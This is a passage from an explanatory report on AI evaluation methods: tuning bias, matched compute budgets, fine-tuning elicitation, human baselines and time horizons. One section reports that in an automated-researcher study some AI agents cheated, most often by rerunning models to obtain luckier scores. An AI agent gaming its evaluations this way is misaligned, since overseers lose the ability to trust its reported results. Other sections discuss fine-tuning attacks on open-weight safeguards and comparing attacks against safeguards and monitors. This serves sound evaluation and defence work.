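When Zhang and colleagues judged each method against its own deployment rule, reporting the highest score was wrong in only 11 cases, the same as SIREN. This second test is probably biased in favor of the winner, because it treats the observed questions as the whole population and so can't detect a candidate that was merely lucky on them. Luck reverses the verdict in fewer than 67 of the 176 cases, but probably in more than 11.

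Their simulation isolates the effect of luck more cleanly by giving every candidate the same true quality. It tested each candidate on 500 items. With 50 candidates, the winner's reported score was 4.29 points too high on average, close to the 4.5 points in the worked example. Conventional 95% confidence intervals don't correct this selection bias, because they are calculated as though there had been only one candidate. In the simulation, such intervals around the winning score contained the true value only 49.3% of the time.

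### Separate data and a record of discarded settings

The standard remedy is the split into exploratory, tuning and evaluation sets mentioned earlier. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends it in its July 2026 best-practice document and refers evaluators to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* for details. The exploratory set is small, so evaluators can read the model's answers closely and find out how it misunderstands the task. Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set until they have fixed the configuration.

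In the earlier example with 50 equally good configurations, the winner would score about 34.5% on the tuning set and about 30% on the evaluation set. Publishing both scores lets readers see how much the search overfit the tuning tasks. An evaluator who splits the tasks can still try more configurations for one system than for another, and so still needs to report how many were tried for each.

A separate evaluation set also protects the result only if the evaluator doesn't tune on it. If a disappointing final score leads the evaluator to change the prompt, the evaluation set has become part of the tuning set. A less obvious problem arises when two cyber tasks share the same software flaw and one is put in each set, because the evaluator can then tune on a near copy of a task in the final test. Keeping all tasks with the same type of flaw in one set would prevent this.

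Splitting a small test suite between tuning and final evaluation makes the final score depend heavily on each task. If AISI reserved 20–30% of its 71 cyber tasks for the final evaluation, as the Network suggests, only 14 to 21 would be left for it, and each would be worth 5 to 7 percentage points. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. Zhang and colleagues tuned on 100 questions and reported results on more than 1,100, which is nearly the opposite split.

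The International Network also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final one. For each revision, they should note what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The Network recommends labelling every log by purpose so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final one.

This record helps readers detect too little tuning as well as too much. A developer that reports a low score on a biology test might have tried 40 prompts, or it might have tried two and had the model refuse both. The final configuration could look identical either way, but only the longer search is much evidence that the model lacks the skill. Publishing the record may be impractical if it contains a working jailbreak, but the developer can still give the number of attempts, their general type and the scores.

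### Fine-tuning to elicit a capability

A high score after fine-tuning can have two explanations. The training may have brought out knowledge the model already had, for example by teaching it the answer format or making it less likely to refuse, or it may have added new knowledge. A few dozen examples in the right format are unlikely to teach a model much biology, but hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist text might.

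Both results can matter for safety. If an attacker can obtain the weights and afford the same training, the risk exists whether the skill was hidden or new. But only the first result shows that the original model had the capability. To tell the two apart, readers need the type and amount of training data, the number of passes through it, the amount of compute used, and how much the data overlapped with the test tasks. They also need a score from before the fine-tuning.

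Reporting only the best of several fine-tuning runs can overstate how well a method typically performs. Two runs with the same data and settings can produce different scores because they start from different random values or see the examples in a different order. Dodge and colleagues cite researchers who extended BERT, an influential 2018 language model, and reported the best of 20 or 100 random starts. Those researchers also published the distribution of results, so others could see how much computing the best score had required. Without such disclosure, readers can't tell whether a fine-tuned model's score came from a single run or the best of a hundred.

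### Equally trained control models

Fine-tuning can also be used to attack a safety method. Anyone with a model's weights can try to train away its safeguards, and the developer can't block them as it could on its own servers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tries to make this harder by removing dangerous material from the pretraining data, the text on which a model first learns. The paper claims that this filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models. The reasoning is that teaching a model knowledge it never acquired should be harder than removing a habit of refusing.

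The most informative way to test the effect of filtering dangerous data out of training is to compare the filtered model with a control that has the same design and training procedure but is trained on the unfiltered data. Suppose a researcher instead compares a filtered model trained on 500 billion tokens with a public model trained on 5 trillion. If the filtered model does worse on a test of dangerous biology, the cause may be the filter or the fact that it was trained on a tenth as much text. A control trained on 500 billion unfiltered tokens would rule out the difference in the amount of text.

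Filtering makes it harder to match the two models' training exactly because it reduces the amount of text. If a filter removes 5% of the documents, the researcher can train the filtered model on less text, repeat some of what remains, or add harmless replacements. Each choice slightly changes what the comparison tests, so the researcher should report which one they made. They should also give both models general tests, because a filtered model that does worse at everything has lost more than the dangerous knowledge.

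To test durability, the researcher fine-tunes both models on dangerous material and tracks how quickly their scores rise. Suppose guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test, and the filtered model starts at 25% and the control at 45%. After 10 million tokens of fine-tuning, they score 27% and 46%. After 500 million, they score 44% and 47%. The filtered model resisted the smaller attack but not the larger one, so a claim of tamper resistance means little unless it states the largest fine-tuning budget tested.

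The attack also needs its own tuning budget, because poorly chosen settings can make fine-tuning fail and the safeguard look durable. Focusing on the best of many attempts is reasonable here, since a real attacker can keep whichever version works. The researcher should still confirm the strongest attack on new questions, because luck can make an attack look stronger than it is.

Training a control can nearly double the cost of the experiment. Even a perfectly matched pair leaves some doubt, because training runs that differ only in their random starts also give slightly different results. Repeating both runs several times would measure this variation, but that is usually too expensive for large models.

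### What counts as development compute

Calling models "equally trained" means little without a rule for counting training effort. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes one for laws that apply to a model once its development passes a set level of cost or computing. It starts from the principle that developers should count all the money and computing they use for technical work in a project. This includes creating and cleaning data, testing intermediate versions, training versions they later discard, and training any teacher model whose outputs help train the final one (distillation).

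Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem with DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. They argue that this figure was misleadingly low because the model learned partly by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose development cost DeepSeek had not reported. Without that cost, the example shows that a narrow count can leave out part of the total, but not how large that part was.

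According to Casper and colleagues, 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of major AI companies, proposes a narrower count that would include only end-to-end training and exclude discarded branches and repeated computation. This figure is easier to calculate and shows the resources needed to repeat the final run. But it leaves out the resources needed to discover which run would work, and it gives developers a reason to move spending into categories that don't count.

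Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out the cost of open models and data that others made and gave away, since anyone can use them and their true cost is often impossible to trace. A developer could exploit this exemption by releasing a half-finished model, downloading it again and counting only the remaining work. To prevent this, they suggest counting anything the same developer released recently, for example within six months before development began. They also treat formal partners as a single developer, so that companies can't divide one project between them to stay below a limit.

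Another exemption covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. It is meant to avoid penalising developers for safety work, but a developer could claim it for work that also improves capabilities. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an auditable justification. They also want itemised reports that explain every exemption and estimate, separate limits for cost and computing, and regular updates to the rules. A single limit is easier to evade because machine-written data costs little but takes a lot of computing, while data written by people is expensive but takes almost no computing.

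These principles need changes before they can support a comparison between safety methods. The exemption for safety work suits a legal threshold, but a researcher testing a safety method needs to measure that work. Suppose filtering uses computing equal to 2% of the main training run, and the researcher discards three earlier filters after trials that use 5% each. The method's total is 2% if the researcher counts only the final filter, but 17% with the discarded trials included. Human labour also needs a separate entry, because Casper and colleagues leave it out of their definition of development. Computing that the filtered model and its control share matters less in this comparison than in a legal total, since it doesn't explain why their scores differ.

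## Comparing systems and methods at equal budgets

Suppose a developer reports that its new harness solves 40% of a set of cyber tasks using 20 million tokens per task, while an older harness solves 30% using 2 million. The new design may be better, or the older one might have done just as well with ten times the tokens. To find out, the evaluator can rerun the older harness with 20 million tokens per task as a matched-budget baseline. If it then solves 38%, eight of the ten points came from the extra tokens and at most two came from the new design.

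If a system's score depends on its budget as well as its design, and the systems being compared had different budgets, the evaluator can't credit the difference in scores to design alone. The comparison is then weak evidence for or against the new design. But a larger budget doesn't always raise scores much. Scores on HealthBench barely rose beyond 16,000 tokens, so comparing a system that had 1 million tokens with one that had 10 million might be fair there.

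*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators should control for cost even if they only care about finding better designs, because retrying can raise accuracy without any new idea. It cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million.

### Which resource to match

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) compare money, tokens and number of queries as units for a budget. They prefer tokens, which reflect both the cost of a run and how long it takes. Equal token counts also mean roughly equal computation for a single model, but not across different models, because a large model does much more computation per token than a small one, and two models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

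Two runs that use the same number of tokens can also cost different amounts. If a model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, a run that reads 9 million tokens and writes 1 million costs $14, while a run that reads 5 million and writes 5 million costs $30.

Money is the natural unit for deciding what to buy, and often for estimating what an attacker could afford. It is less useful for lasting scientific comparisons because prices fall and some companies get better rates than others. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend dollar costs for choosing a product and measures such as training compute for research on models. They warn buyers against substitutes for price. Mistral, for example, compared its models with rivals by active parameters, the parameters used to process each token. On that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B looked about as expensive as Meta's Llama 2 13B,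 but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

Attempts and queries are easy to count in advance, but they vary in length. Wang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, in which six copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise them over three rounds. This takes 18 queries, close to the 20 that the researchers allowed a simple baseline. But the copies reread the earlier discussion in every later round, so debate compares even less favourably with the baseline when the budget is in tokens.

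Tuning is harder to combine with the other units because a developer pays for it once and can then use the result many times. Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that would keep a question-answering agent accurate at a lower running cost. Compared with a standard automatic tuner, the search cut running costs by 53% with one model and 41% with another. But the search also cost money, and the new agents became cheaper overall only after about 1,350 tasks. The standard version would therefore be cheaper for an evaluator running 200 tasks, even though the new one would save money for a company running a million. If a report lists tuning and running costs separately, readers can work out the total for their own use.

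### Nominal and realised budgets

The nominal budget is the limit an evaluator sets, and the realised budget is what a system uses, which can be very different. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined their own earlier comparison of AutoML systems, which automatically choose and tune machine-learning models for tabular data. They had compared their system, Orcetra, with the established systems FLAML and AutoGluon on 513 datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

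The median time per dataset was 62 seconds for AutoGluon, 70 for FLAML and 120 for Orcetra. Orcetra checked the clock only before training each candidate model, so a candidate that started in the 59th second could run until it finished. On one dataset Orcetra took 1,351 seconds.

Zhang and Zhao then repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets, with an external deadline and an equal share of the machine for each system. They also fixed a separate flaw, Orcetra's use of the test data to choose its best candidate. Orcetra's win rate on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining lead over each rival was small enough to be due to chance.

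It is uncertain how much of this fall came from unequal computing time, though the doubled running time itself is much better established. Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches under both selection rules and found that choosing on the test data accounted for 4.8 points. They attribute most of the remaining 20 or so points to computing time, but they inferred this by subtraction and never tested a change to the time limit alone. An earlier experiment complicates their explanation. With a 30-second limit and one dataset running at a time, Orcetra and FLAML took nearly the same median time, yet Orcetra still won on 78.4% of datasets. The paper also appeared before the corrected run was complete, with several of its figures still marked as pending.

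Even a strictly enforced time limit can give systems different amounts of computation if the machine is busier during some runs. In a later run on 131 datasets under heavier load, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, although its score was unchanged on 117 of the datasets. FLAML and AutoGluon kept closer to the time limit, so they did less computation on the slower machine.

Language models can also use very different shares of the same token budget. If two models may each use up to 50 million tokens, one might submit its answers after 8 million on average and the other after 45 million. The comparison is still a fair test of what each model achieves with up to 50 million tokens, since the first model could have continued. But readers can learn little from it about which model does more with the same number of tokens unless the evaluator also reports how many each one used.

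Public leaderboards often omit the cost of each run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at about $46,000, which can be calculated because that leaderboard tracks the cost of each run. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which listed 101 agents built on 23 harnesses, does not include these costs. Readers comparing two of its agents can't tell from the leaderboard whether the higher-ranked one is better designed or simply cost more to run.

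### One long attempt or 25 short ones

Systems with equal total budgets can still use them differently. An evaluator with 50 million tokens per task could allow one long attempt or 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. AISI's hypothetical model from earlier scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so one long attempt at each task gives 30%. The result of 25 short attempts depends on how the model's 5% success rate is spread across tasks.

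| Chance of success per short attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 25 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 72% |
| 20% on a quarter of the tasks, zero on the rest | 25% |
| 100% on 5% of the tasks, zero on the rest | 5% |

The 72% comes from 1 − 0.95^25 and assumes that attempts are independent. Short attempts do better than the long one in the first case and worse in the other two, even though all three models average 5% per attempt.

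With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 25 independent attempts have a 72% chance of producing at least one correct answer. To benefit from this, a user also needs a checker that can identify a correct answer, because picking one of the 25 at random succeeds only 5% of the time. Many cyber tasks have a built-in checker, but open-ended expert questions often don't.

Choosing the most common answer can sometimes replace a checker. Wang and colleagues show that, as the number of attempts grows, the chance that most are correct approaches 100% if each attempt succeeds more than half the time and zero if it succeeds less often than that. The most common answer doesn't need a majority, so it can still be right at lower success rates if the wrong answers are scattered. In the 5% example, at least two of the 25 answers are correct about 36% of the time, which would be enough if no two wrong answers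 matched. But models often repeat the same mistake, which then becomes the most common answer. Access to a checker is therefore a resource too, and a comparison is unequal if only one system has it.

Real models also differ in how well they use short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs beat one long run on TerminalBench by 72% to 66% at the largest total budget. The short runs moved ahead only at a total of 5 to 10 million tokens, compared with about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, even at the full 10 million tokens. An evaluator who splits the budget will therefore tend to report a smaller gap between old and new models than one who doesn't.

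### Conclusions that changed at equal budgets

In several cases in research on elaborate AI agents, a simple baseline performed much better than expected. Kapoor and colleagues tested three agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their code, explored alternative solutions or reflected on their failures. One simple baseline called the model up to five times, increasing the randomness of its output each time, until the code passed the example tests supplied with the problem.

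This baseline was about as accurate as the best agent, with no statistically significant difference. Two of the agents cost over 50% more to run than the baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more. The agents had no clear advantage even though they spent more, and matching the budgets would have given the baseline more to spend. However, HumanEval problems are easy by current standards, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that the agents' more elaborate techniques may help with harder programming.

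Wang and colleagues compared self-consistency, their baseline, with debate and Reflexion at matched budgets of up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, while Reflexion has the model criticise and revise its own work. Self-consistency usually won on four of the five datasets and did about as well as the other methods on the fifth. In the first round of debate, six copies of the model answer independently, which is the same as self-consistency. In later rounds the copies read one another's answers and the range of answers narrows, which may make them more likely to settle on a wrong one.

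Tree of Thoughts, which explores several partial solutions and drops the weak ones, was an exception. On a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, it lost clearly to self-consistency with GPT-3.5 but won by a wide margin with GPT-4. It still won after the researchers accounted for its larger budget, because the simpler strategies had stopped improving. A matched comparison can favour the more complicated method, and the winner may depend on the model.

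Both papers used models that are now old. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much larger test of harnesses for mathematical discovery. A model proposes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the harness decides which to develop further. The baseline harness always builds on the best program so far. The researchers tested 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem, and gave every run within a combination the same number of proposals.

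The most successful harness usually built on the best program but chose from all earlier programs 20% of the time. It beat the baseline on a majority of the 12 combinations in 91% of simulated comparisons. If the researchers had tested only one harness, a result this strong would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.023). After correcting for the number of harnesses they tried, the *p*-value was 0.68, which is no real evidence of an advantage. The full versions of OpenEvolve, an established and more elaborate system, scored lowest on the same measure, at 3%.

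Gupta and colleagues gave each harness the same number of proposals, not the same number of tokens. This probably favoured OpenEvolve, which uses more input tokens per proposal because it adds earlier programs to the prompt. The study is better at ruling out large, general advantages than small ones, because each harness had only five runs per combination.

Gupta and colleagues found an improvement that extra spending can't explain. Their method starts 12 runs with various harnesses and cuts them to five, then two, then one as early results come in. It uses as much computing as five complete runs. In simulations based on the recorded runs, it averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline.

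*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, August 2026) had a less decisive result. It tested whether dividing a tax problem among several AI workers improves accuracy. Santos preregistered the study, fixing the criteria for judging it before seeing the results. On 40 artificial cases, each repeated five times, a two-worker system scored 83.0% using an average of 14,590 tokens per case, while a single agent scored 75.5% using 11,899.

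Santos then gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples and space for notes. The agent used 13,230 tokens, within the preset 10% margin of the two-worker system, and scored 76.5%. Its score was 6.5 points below the two-worker system's, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.5 points below to 2.5 points above. Following the preregistered rule, Santos reports that a larger budget could explain the two-worker system's advantage. Santos also notes that the data lean towards a real benefit from dividing the work, but forty cases are too few to tell.

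Another of Santos's experiments suggests that a longer prompt may have been a poor use of the extra tokens. When Santos forced a one-worker version to time out and restart, its accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, above the two-worker system's normal score. It also used about 33,000 tokens per case, more than twice as many as the two-worker system. The study wasn't designed to explain this gain, but it shows that a matched baseline can look weak if the evaluator uses its token budget poorly.

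### Objections to equal budgets

Some methods are valuable because they make good use of a larger budget, so testing them only on a small one would miss their purpose. Santos cites Anthropic's report that a system of several agents beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research benchmark, using roughly 15 times as many tokens. The evaluator can match the budgets by giving the single agent 15 times as many tokens to retry, check its work or run for longer. If the single agent stops improving early, the evaluator can credit the multi-agent system with using the rest of the budget productively. If the single agent catches up, customers may still want to buy the multi-agent system, but the developer shouldn't attribute the gain to teamwork between agents.

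Budgets that are equal in one unit may also be unequal in another. One system might use twice the tokens at half the price, while another finishes sooner by using more machines. No single unit can settle every such comparison, but evaluators can report several. If the same system wins at equal tokens, equal cost and equal time, the choice of unit doesn't affect the conclusion. Otherwise, evaluators should state that the winner depends on the unit, because users short of time and users short of money should choose different systems.

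A comparison at one matched budget can also mislead if the systems' capability curves cross. System A might lead at 1 million tokens and system B at 20 million, so an evaluator could favour either one by choosing a budget that looks fair. Comparing the systems across a wide range of budgets, including the amounts that likely users and attackers could afford, avoids this problem.

Equal conditions are least suitable for a claim about the most a system can do. OpenAI says the ideal way to draw out a system's best performance would be a custom harness for every task and system, though it considers this impractical for now. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold should use the harness that suits that model best, even if no other model gets the same one. Any comparison with another model's score is then a comparison of whole systems, harness included.

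Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark's standard harness, which is the same for every model, and 95% on a harness its developer built for it. The 95% score is better evidence of what the model can do with a suitable harness, but comparing it with another model's score on the standard harness would credit the first model with 35 points that came from the change of set-up. Readers can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the 35-point gap came from the harness's design and how much from any difference in budget.

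### Comparing generations of models

Unequal budgets can also make models appear to improve over time. AISI estimates that current frontier models can complete cyber tasks roughly 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks roughly 14 hours long with 50 million. If an evaluator tested last year's model at the lower limit and this year's at the higher one, the measured task length could rise sevenfold even if the newer model were no better. At AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, that increase would look like about 13 months of progress.

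Using the same budget for both models removes this error, but the measured rate of progress still depends on the size of that budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The trend was steeper because the larger budget increased task length by a larger factor for newer models. If the factor had been the same for every model, the doubling rate would not have changed.

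Suppose a larger budget increases the length of tasks an older model can manage from 30 minutes to 90 minutes, and the length a newer model can manage from 2 hours to 14. At the lower budget, the newer model's tasks are four times as long as the older model's, which is two doublings. At the higher budget, they are about nine times as long, or 3.2 doublings. If the models came out a year apart, the estimated doubling time would be six months at the lower budget and just under four months at the higher one.

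AISI's 60% figure covers only narrow cyber tasks and a year of releases. Dividing the earlier estimate of 4.7 months by 1.6 would be a mistake, because that estimate covers a longer period, starting in late 2024. The direction of the result fits other evidence. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations task by task on six benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. This suggests that recent progress comes more from solving harder tasks than from solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, and a low limit hides much of that gain. Progress is also uneven, since AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

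McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a large shared range. If an older model is no longer available to test, a comparison over that range may be impossible. The evaluator can still cut off the new model's runs at the budget limit used for the older model's published score, and report that score alongside its full-budget score.

### Equal attack effort

When evaluators compare safeguards, the attacker's budget matters most. Suppose safeguard A lets through 0.5% of attack attempts and safeguard B, the weaker one, lets through 1%. If testers make 100 independent attempts against A and ten against B, they have a 39% chance of getting past A at least once and a 10% chance of getting past B. Reporting only whether the testers broke each safeguard would probably make B look stronger. With 100 attempts against each, the chances are 39% for A and 63% for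 B. With 1,000 attempts against each, both would almost certainly fail, and the difference between them would matter little to a persistent attacker.

Attack effort also includes the testers' skill, working hours and knowledge of the safeguard, and any software they build. If experts spend 40 hours developing an attack on safeguard A and then try the same attack on safeguard B, they haven't made an equal effort against B, which may resist only because nobody adapted the attack to it. In a fairer test, testers of similar skill spend the same number of hours developing an attack on each safeguard from scratch. If they build a custom harness to automate attacks on one safeguard, they should have the time and tools to build one for the other.

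Comparing safeguards at an equal number of attempts can be unfair to one that works by slowing attackers down. If safeguard A suspends an account after five blocked requests and safeguard B never does, testers might make 50 attempts against A in a week and 5,000 against B. Requiring 5,000 attempts against both would remove one of A's main advantages from the comparison. In this case, it makes more sense to give testers equal time and money for each safeguard and report the number of attempts they made as part of the result.

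The ranking may also depend on the attacker, since one safeguard may do better against amateurs and another against experts. Testing both safeguards at several levels of effort would show where the ranking changes.

Defenders also need equal resources. If a new monitor reviews each answer with ten calls to a model and catches more attacks than an older monitor that makes one call, a useful baseline would be the older monitor making ten calls and combining its verdicts. The evaluator should also set both monitors to block the same share of legitimate requests, because a monitor can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything.

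## Human and no-AI baselines

The right human baseline depends on the question. To test whether a model outperforms people at a task, such as planning a laboratory experiment, a developer needs people to do the same task under conditions comparable to the model's. To measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it, the developer needs a similar group of people who have the same resources but no AI. For marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what is already available, the baseline is people using the best existing tools, including earlier models.

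Comparing a model with experts, with novices working without AI, and with existing tools can give different results. A model might beat experts on written virology questions but barely help a novice who can't spot its mistakes or use a pipette properly. Or it might help that novice a great deal but add no marginal risk, because last year's free model helps just as much.

### What a human baseline should report

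In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) set out a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, and used a checklist based on it to review 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to compare AI with people reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance.

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, similarly asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Readers also need to know the time limit and the pay, since people may do worse if they are rushed or have little reason to try.

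The fewer people in a human baseline, the more of the difference between their average score and a model's could be luck. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average is about 9 points with three experts and about 3 points with 30. A model's 10-point lead over three experts is therefore weak evidence that it is better than experts in general.

Expertise can matter even more. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people fixing problems in METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Both groups were skilled, but the maintainers already knew the code. An agent that took twice as long as a maintainer would be slower than one baseline and faster than the other.

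The baseline in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why pay and tools matter. The researchers recruited 424 people through the online research platform Prolific and excluded four who failed attention checks. Participants earned £15 an hour and completed an average of 18 items in about 53 minutes, or about three minutes and 74 pence per item. They could use AI tools but not rely on them exclusively. These conditions may suit a study of how people and AI work together, but anyone who used the scores as a no-AI baseline would probably underestimate uplift.

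### Equal time, equal cost and equal tools

Giving people and agents equal time shows which gets further by a deadline, while giving them equal budgets shows which achieves more for the same money. Giving them the same tools helps separate skill from access to resources, such as a search engine or a fast computer. But if those tools include an AI assistant, the human baseline measures people working with AI.

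On METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven machine-learning research tasks, whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time budget. According to *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts with a two-hour budget, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. The tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, so the 32-hour comparison is better evidence about repeated eight-hour attempts than about one person working for 32 hours. Kwa and colleagues report that the experts had AI tools, so neither result measures how people perform without AI.

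One explanation for the change is that agents start quickly but run out of useful things to try. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. Extra spending on agents therefore stops paying off sooner than extra spending on people.

METR (2026) proposes measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. This requires adding up the cost of tokens, experiments and labour in a single currency. METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster, and estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour.

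More recent evidence from research tasks favours AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts at designing machine-learning experiments and interpreting the results. Each person or model proposed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them. Humans and models had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one GPU and 120 hours of elapsed time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

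The baseline favoured the experts in one respect. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt, whereas each model's result was an average over six runs. If three equally skilled experts attempt a task and their scores are normally distributed, the best score averages about 0.85 standard deviations above their true mean.

Other conditions favoured the model. It had a time limit but no token limit, while the experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. Four tasks were too few to establish the size of the drop, and no experts tried this version, so it is unclear whether they would have lost less efficiency.

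Opus 5.5 and the experts had equal budgets of computing and clock time, but an average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including salary. At equal cost, the model would have had about 32 times as much to spend, which could have widened its lead.

A laboratory can also match the materials used. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports that an AI agent reached a 58.8% yield in a chemical reaction after 23 experiments, while a human-directed campaign reached 70.9% after 50. With the same budget for consumables, the human-directed campaign reached 63.9%, which reduced the gap from about 12 percentage points to 5. A human operator also helped the agent, sending it 69 messages.

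### Anthropic's comparison with 28 researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of people and AI, but the conditions were too different to rank one against the other. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in smaller models. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on at least one of the problems.

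People proposed ideas for seven problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for people. It also describes Claude's best method as 20% better than the best human proposal, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

| Condition | People | Agents |
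|---|---|---|
| Working time | Up to 8 hours per idea | Up to 48 hours, with five agents in parallel |
| Feedback | No chance to revise an idea after testing | A score after each tested method |
| Methods tested per problem | About 4 on average | About 150 |
| Cost per hour | $150 per person | About $4 per agent, excluding training compute |

The agents' advantage in feedback may matter most. A researcher whose idea failed because of a poorly chosen learning rate could not change the rate and try again, but an agent could. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Of the 39 methods with confirmed cheating, 26 involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

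The agents' methods worked on benchmarks the agents had not optimised for, so their success was not just luck. But this doesn't show that people would have done worse with the same chance to improve their ideas.

Matching labour costs alone would have made the comparison more unequal in other ways, because the agents could have run for longer on the same money. Thirty human ideas at eight hours each cost up to $36,000, while seven full runs with five agents cost at most about $6,700 in model use. Chen and colleagues reject a direct comparison and instead suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. A fairer comparison would either let people see their scores and revise as often as the agents, or test the human ideas against the agents' first proposals, before either side had feedback.

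### Measured and estimated task times

METR's time horizons compare AI with people indirectly, by using the time a person needs as a measure of a task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues model an agent's chance of success as

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability and equals 50% when *t* = *h*. An error in the human times therefore carries over into the agent's horizon.

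Even measured times depend on how a study treats failed attempts. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the longer task sets. For most tasks, Kwa and colleagues calculated *t* as the geometric mean of the successful times alone. Suppose two people finish a task in four and nine hours, while two others give up after ten. The task is rated at six hours, although half the people couldn't do it in ten. Dropping the failures makes the task look shorter and can make the agent's horizon too short. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of models answering without written reasoning, also took its human times only from the 495 of 733 attempts that were correct.

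METR has no measured human times for many of its long tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, it increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of the 31 had measured human times, compared with six of the earlier 14. METR estimated the rest. Long baselines are expensive because even one eight-hour attempt takes a skilled person a full day, and many attempts fail.

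If every estimate of human completion time were double the true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the estimated rate of progress would not change. An error limited to long tasks would distort the rate too, because those tasks mainly affect the newest models' horizons. Suppose horizons appear to rise from one hour to eight in a year, which is one doubling every four months. If people really complete the long tasks in half the estimated time, the newest model's horizon is closer to four hours, and the doubling time is about six months.

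Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark whose task times are estimates. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on it, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suggest that the estimates may be too short for the easier tasks, which would make older models look weaker and progress look faster.

Published confidence intervals don't fully cover this kind of error. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. It calculated the interval by resampling tasks and runs, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that most of the long estimates are wrong in the same direction. METR could show how much such errors matter by marking which times are estimates and recalculating the horizon with those times halved and doubled.

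Poor incentives can also have a large effect. The blog post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses an alternative horizon based on where the performance curves for AI and people intersect. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, this horizon would be only 35.9 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The author's forecast for human-level performance changes much less, from early to late 2026.

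### A randomised trial with novices

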